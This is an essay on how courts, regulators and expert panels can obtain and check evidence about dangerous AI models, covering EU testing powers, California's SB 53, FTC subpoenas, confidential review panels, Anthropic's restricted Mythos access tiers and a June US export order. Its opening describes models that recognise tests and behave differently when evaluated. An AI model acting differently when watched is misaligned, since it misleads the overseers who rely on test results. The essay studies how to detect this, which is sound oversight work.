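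Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. That uncertainty matters little if the question is whether the model can carry out such an attack at all, since one success shows that it can. A claim that a model is safe is harder to support, because a model may fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that models now distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model might therefore refuse a task during a test that it would perform for a real attacker.

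A judge who reads only the failure rate cannot tell whether the model failed because it suspected a test, and neither can a tester who can only send prompts. The AI Office's right to change a model's state while it runs could help. Testers could then look for internal signs that the model suspects a test, suppress them and repeat the task. If the failure rate drops sharply, the first result was misleading.

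### California's redactions and the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

California gets evidence mainly by requiring companies to publish it. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, along with a report on each new advanced model. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

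No state official has to approve the redactions before publication. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law for up to $1 million per violation, and could seek the full text during an investigation. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the EU's law may not cover. But that office mostly plans for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and would probably need outside help to find a weakness in the summaries.

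The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices generally, has used a much older power, the subpoena. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

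The FTC is well placed to investigate whether a company's public safety statements match its internal documents. Comparing the two requires little knowledge of AI, as METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports showed. The FTC would find it much harder to decide whether a model is dangerous. If a company refuses a demand, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it, so a judge may have to decide which technical documents are relevant. The president can now dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, which gives a company in dispute with the administration some reason to doubt that an investigation is only about consumers.

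### Confidential panels of experts

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way for experts to examine dangerous evidence without making it public. They want NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, to adopt it for papers that claim an advanced model is safe enough. Authors would publish their test materials unless doing so would be harmful, in which case they would show the materials in confidence to a panel of five to seven people from universities and national AI safety institutes. The panel would then state publicly whether the evidence was adequate.

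Authors who could not share the material even with a panel could still mention the result, but could not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or ready for release. This rule is the most useful part of the proposal because it limits how strong a claim can be when nobody independent has checked it. A regulator or court could apply the same rule to a safety case. Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, and what uncertainty remained. A judge without technical training could ask about all three.

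One objection is that the companies under review could capture the panel, since few people understand these tests and many of those who do have worked for the leading developers. The proposal sets fixed three-year terms and bars members from reviewing anyone they have collaborated with in the past five years. These rules would help, but they would also shrink the small pool of experts. National institutes recruit from the same companies. Transformer mentions that Geoffrey Irving came to the British institute from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. An expert with no such history would be more independent, but might know less about how a developer's tests go wrong. A panel would probably need both kinds of expert, with their past employment on public record.

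Leaks are the other main worry. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require confidentiality agreements and keep a log of who opened each file. The log can identify a leaker only after the damage is done. But a developer's own staff already handle this material, so half a dozen vetted readers working in a secure room should add only a little risk. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that even a confidential review may be impossible for the most hazardous tests, such as live trials of help with biological weapons.

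The pilot would cover at most five papers per conference, and a company could avoid it by publishing its safety claims on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. That may persuade a company with good results, but one with weak evidence would still have good reason to avoid review. In Europe, the AI Office could prevent this by appointing a similar panel to carry out an evaluation under Article 92, which a developer cannot refuse without risking a fine.

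## Restricted access to powerful models: who can review the decision

The AI Office can order a developer to take a model off the European market but cannot make a developer give anyone access to one. A developer that considers a model too dangerous for general release therefore usually decides for itself who may use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026. In June, the US government restricted two later Anthropic models under a law that exempts such decisions from most of the tests courts usually apply.

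### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, and wanted to develop safeguards against its most dangerous outputs before offering models of this kind more widely.

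Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Once the company releases the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text existed in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious or even real.

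A vetted reviewer could have checked the main claim without publishing anything dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a security team picked 60 of the secret flaws at random and confirmed that 57 were real and serious. Between about 86% and 98% of the flaws on the whole list would then probably be real and serious. The team would need to pick its sample from the complete list, because a sample chosen by Anthropic would prove much less. The AI Security Institute's test on a simulated network did not show whether the list was accurate.

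Even an accurate list would not settle whether to restrict the model. That also depends on how soon other developers will have a similar model and whether defenders can use the extra time. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Results from the first two months support his view. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that users had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws.

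### Who got access

Anthropic's eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. In its announcement, Anthropic did not explain how it had chosen among the many organisations that fit this description. It mentioned "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but did not name the agencies or describe the evidence they saw.

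In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic set the security criteria that new members had to meet. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and OpenAI was vetting users of its own models in a similar way (Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026)).

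On 6 October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three published tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three include newer versions of Mythos, with safeguards that vary by tier.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
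| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Applicants can now read the criteria in advance. A small testing firm, for example, can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. An independent researcher, however skilled, cannot apply for that tier. Anyone Anthropic refuses may reapply after seven days, but the rules do not commit Anthropic to giving reasons and mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

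These tiers may soon matter more, because approved users might receive models that the public cannot have. Under the October rules, the tiers are to receive new models "moving forward". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company also delayed training its next model by six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

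A general pause is even harder to contest than a refused application, because no applicant can argue that Anthropic treated a competitor better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits. These laws would help outsiders judge whether a model is safe to release or to use inside the company, but they would not give a refused user a right to have the decision reviewed.

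### Contesting a private refusal

An American court cannot review Anthropic's refusal to give a researcher access the way it would review a federal agency's decision. The usual tests come from the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to federal agencies, and the constitutional rights to free speech and fair procedure generally bind only government. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind even a private company that New York City had chosen to run public-access television channels.

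English courts are slightly more flexible. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review a private panel that policed company takeovers, because the panel performed a public function. Deciding who may use a dangerous tool looks a little like regulation, but Anthropic is choosing its own customers, whereas the takeover panel governed a whole market with the government's support.

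Decisions about the top tier are less clearly private, because Anthropic reviews those applications "in collaboration with the US government". A refused company could argue that officials effectively made the decision, so it should count as the government's. American courts normally require proof that officials compelled or strongly encouraged the private decision, so proof of consultation would not be enough. The company would need records of Anthropic's discussions with officials, which it does not have.

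Contract law mostly helps people who already have access. A customer can sue if a developer cuts off a service it promised to provide, but an applicant who never got access has no promise to enforce. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

A smaller security company might use competition law to complain that Anthropic gave its competitors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks a head start by making them launch partners. US law usually lets a company choose whom it deals with. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a dominant company ended a profitable arrangement with a competitor. The Supreme Court kept that exception narrow in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The smaller company would have a better case if it could prove that the partners had agreed with Anthropic to keep it out.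 In Europe, a dominant company may have to supply something its competitors cannot do without, but it is difficult to show that they cannot do without Anthropic's model when OpenAI offers a comparable programme.

A competition lawsuit would probably fail, but it could test the evidence more thoroughly than any other route. If the case got past the early stages, Anthropic would have to defend its security reasons, and the plaintiff's experts could read its internal tests under a confidentiality order.

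A foreign government can bargain, and in some places it has regulatory powers to obtain evidence, but it cannot normally compel a company in another country to supply a model.

### The US order of 12 June

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against cyber misuse, and offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected users. Days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even a foreign employee working in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

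A US company had reportedly told the government that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the fear that users could use it to find unknown flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic, however, said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no details, that officials had supplied only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws. It added that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

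A technical expert could have tested the disputed claims fairly quickly by giving the same code to Fable, with and without the jailbreak, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then comparing the flaws each found. If GPT-5.5 had done as well as the jailbroken Fable, there would have been little reason to restrict only Anthropic. The government could have replied that the jailbreak might also work on harder targets, but the expert could have tested some of those too.

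Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" using Mythos 5 on 26 June and revoked the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Fable returned the next day with additional safeguards. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. The order never appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France complained at the G7 summit in June that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight.

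Also on 26 June, another AI developer released new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. This kind of restriction may be harder to challenge than the order to Anthropic, because the government can say that the developer agreed to it.

### What export-control law leaves to judges

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts functions under the Act, including such orders, from the main administrative-law rules on public notice, hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The two exceptions concern hearings on penalties. A judge therefore cannot apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to an ordinary licensing decision. Even if Commerce misread a test result as badly as the Pentagon misread WuXi's shareholding, that mistake alone would not normally be enough to overturn the order.

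Constitutional claims remain possible because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that courts should not read a law as barring them unless Congress says so very clearly. Anthropic could have argued that the government denied it fair procedure by acting without notice, or that the order was retaliation for its speech. It had already made a retaliation claim in its dispute with the Pentagon. But the order most affected foreigners abroad, who generally cannot invoke the US Constitution.

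A challenger can also argue that Commerce exceeded its powers. Mondaq notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. The order also applied to foreigners from every country, although the rule it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the letter targeted the models without identifying the controlled items they might help someone produce. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce often sends chip exporters private letters about particular customers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

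A judge can assess these objections by reading a statute, without having to understand a jailbreak. They are stronger than most challenges to a security decision, but the procedural route is narrow. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared a claim of this kind to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Such a claim usually succeeds only if the agency has plainly defied a specific limit on its powers.

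No judge ruled on the June order. Legion LegalTech, a software company whose developers in Canada lost access, sued on 23 June, claiming a contractual right to use Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It withdrew the case after the government rescinded the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). Anthropic had far more evidence about the jailbreak but was not a party to the case. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes the company thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". A company that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate, which leaves any lawsuit to customers who know much less.

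### A committee for contested restrictions

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of practice with a procedure for ruling on "infohazards", information that could cause harm if it spread. The code has four levels of disclosure, so researchers need not choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It is meant to let independent reviewers inspect and contest safety claims, but it does not certify that any system is safe. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. The code covers research claims, so a developer would have to adapt the infohazard procedure for disputes about access to a model.

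Suppose Anthropic created a committee of two security researchers, a specialist in AI testing, a lawyer and a hospital's head of security, none of whom work for Anthropic. The committee must give written reasons, and a refused applicant can ask five new people to review the decision. An independent researcher believes a flaw in a hospital's infusion pumps could let an attacker change a patient's dose. The manufacturer doubts it. The researcher wants the model to write a working attack on a pump she owns, but as an individual she can apply only for Defense Access.

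The committee would need Anthropic's evidence about what the model can do with the relevant safeguards off. It would also have to consider whether the researcher is honest and whether someone could steal her account. The security researchers could judge whether she needs a working attack, since a crash report might be enough to convince the manufacturer. If she does, an approved testing firm could run the model for her and keep the attack code.

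The written reasons would determine whether she could make use of the second review. If the only reason given was that her request was "too dangerous", she would have nothing to answer. If the reason was that her computer was insecure, she could fix that or offer to work at the testing firm. The committee could put hazardous details in a confidential annex for the second panel, but she could not correct mistakes there.

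A fresh panel has no earlier decision to defend. But it might rely on the same file from Anthropic and repeat the first panel's mistake, so it should be able to request new tests. Neither panel could do much for the person seeking review if Anthropic were free to ignore its decision.

A calculation with invented figures shows what appeals might gain and risk. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 10 of them plan attacks. Anthropic's checks stop nine of the 10 but also turn away 99 honest defenders, so about 92% of the people refused are honest. If the committee then admits 66 of those defenders and one of the nine attackers, the number of attackers with access doubles from one to two. Whether the benefit justifies the added risk depends on how much damage one attacker could do, so the committee could not decide well from the applicants' files alone.

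### Reasons to leave the decision to the developer

A developer can act faster than any committee. It knows its model's weaknesses, sees attempted misuse as it happens and can withdraw an account within minutes. If a new jailbreak is spreading, even a day's delay could cause serious harm. An outside committee would also add people who might leak unfixed flaws or have their computers hacked.

These are strong reasons to let the developer's refusal take effect immediately, but weaker reasons to make it final, because the researcher can remain excluded while a panel considers her appeal. To decide whether one person should test an infusion pump, the panel would need test results for that kind of task, not Anthropic's list of unfixed flaws. A few people could read those results on Anthropic's premises.

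Supporters of leaving the decision to developers can add that a company loses sales when it withholds a model, so it has little reason to exaggerate the danger. But a limited release can attract publicity and favour large customers. Anthropic gave partners up to $100 million in free usage and planned to charge them for Mythos Preview afterwards.

The June order also supports the developer's side. If Anthropic's account is right, officials shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a minor problem. That would show that an outside reviewer with that much power and little technical checking can do more harm than the company it corrects. A committee that could review only individual refusals could not make a mistake on that scale.

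Anthropic has accepted part of the case for outside involvement. Its April announcement suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic could begin with its own access programme by giving refused applicants reasons and letting someone outside the company hear their appeals.
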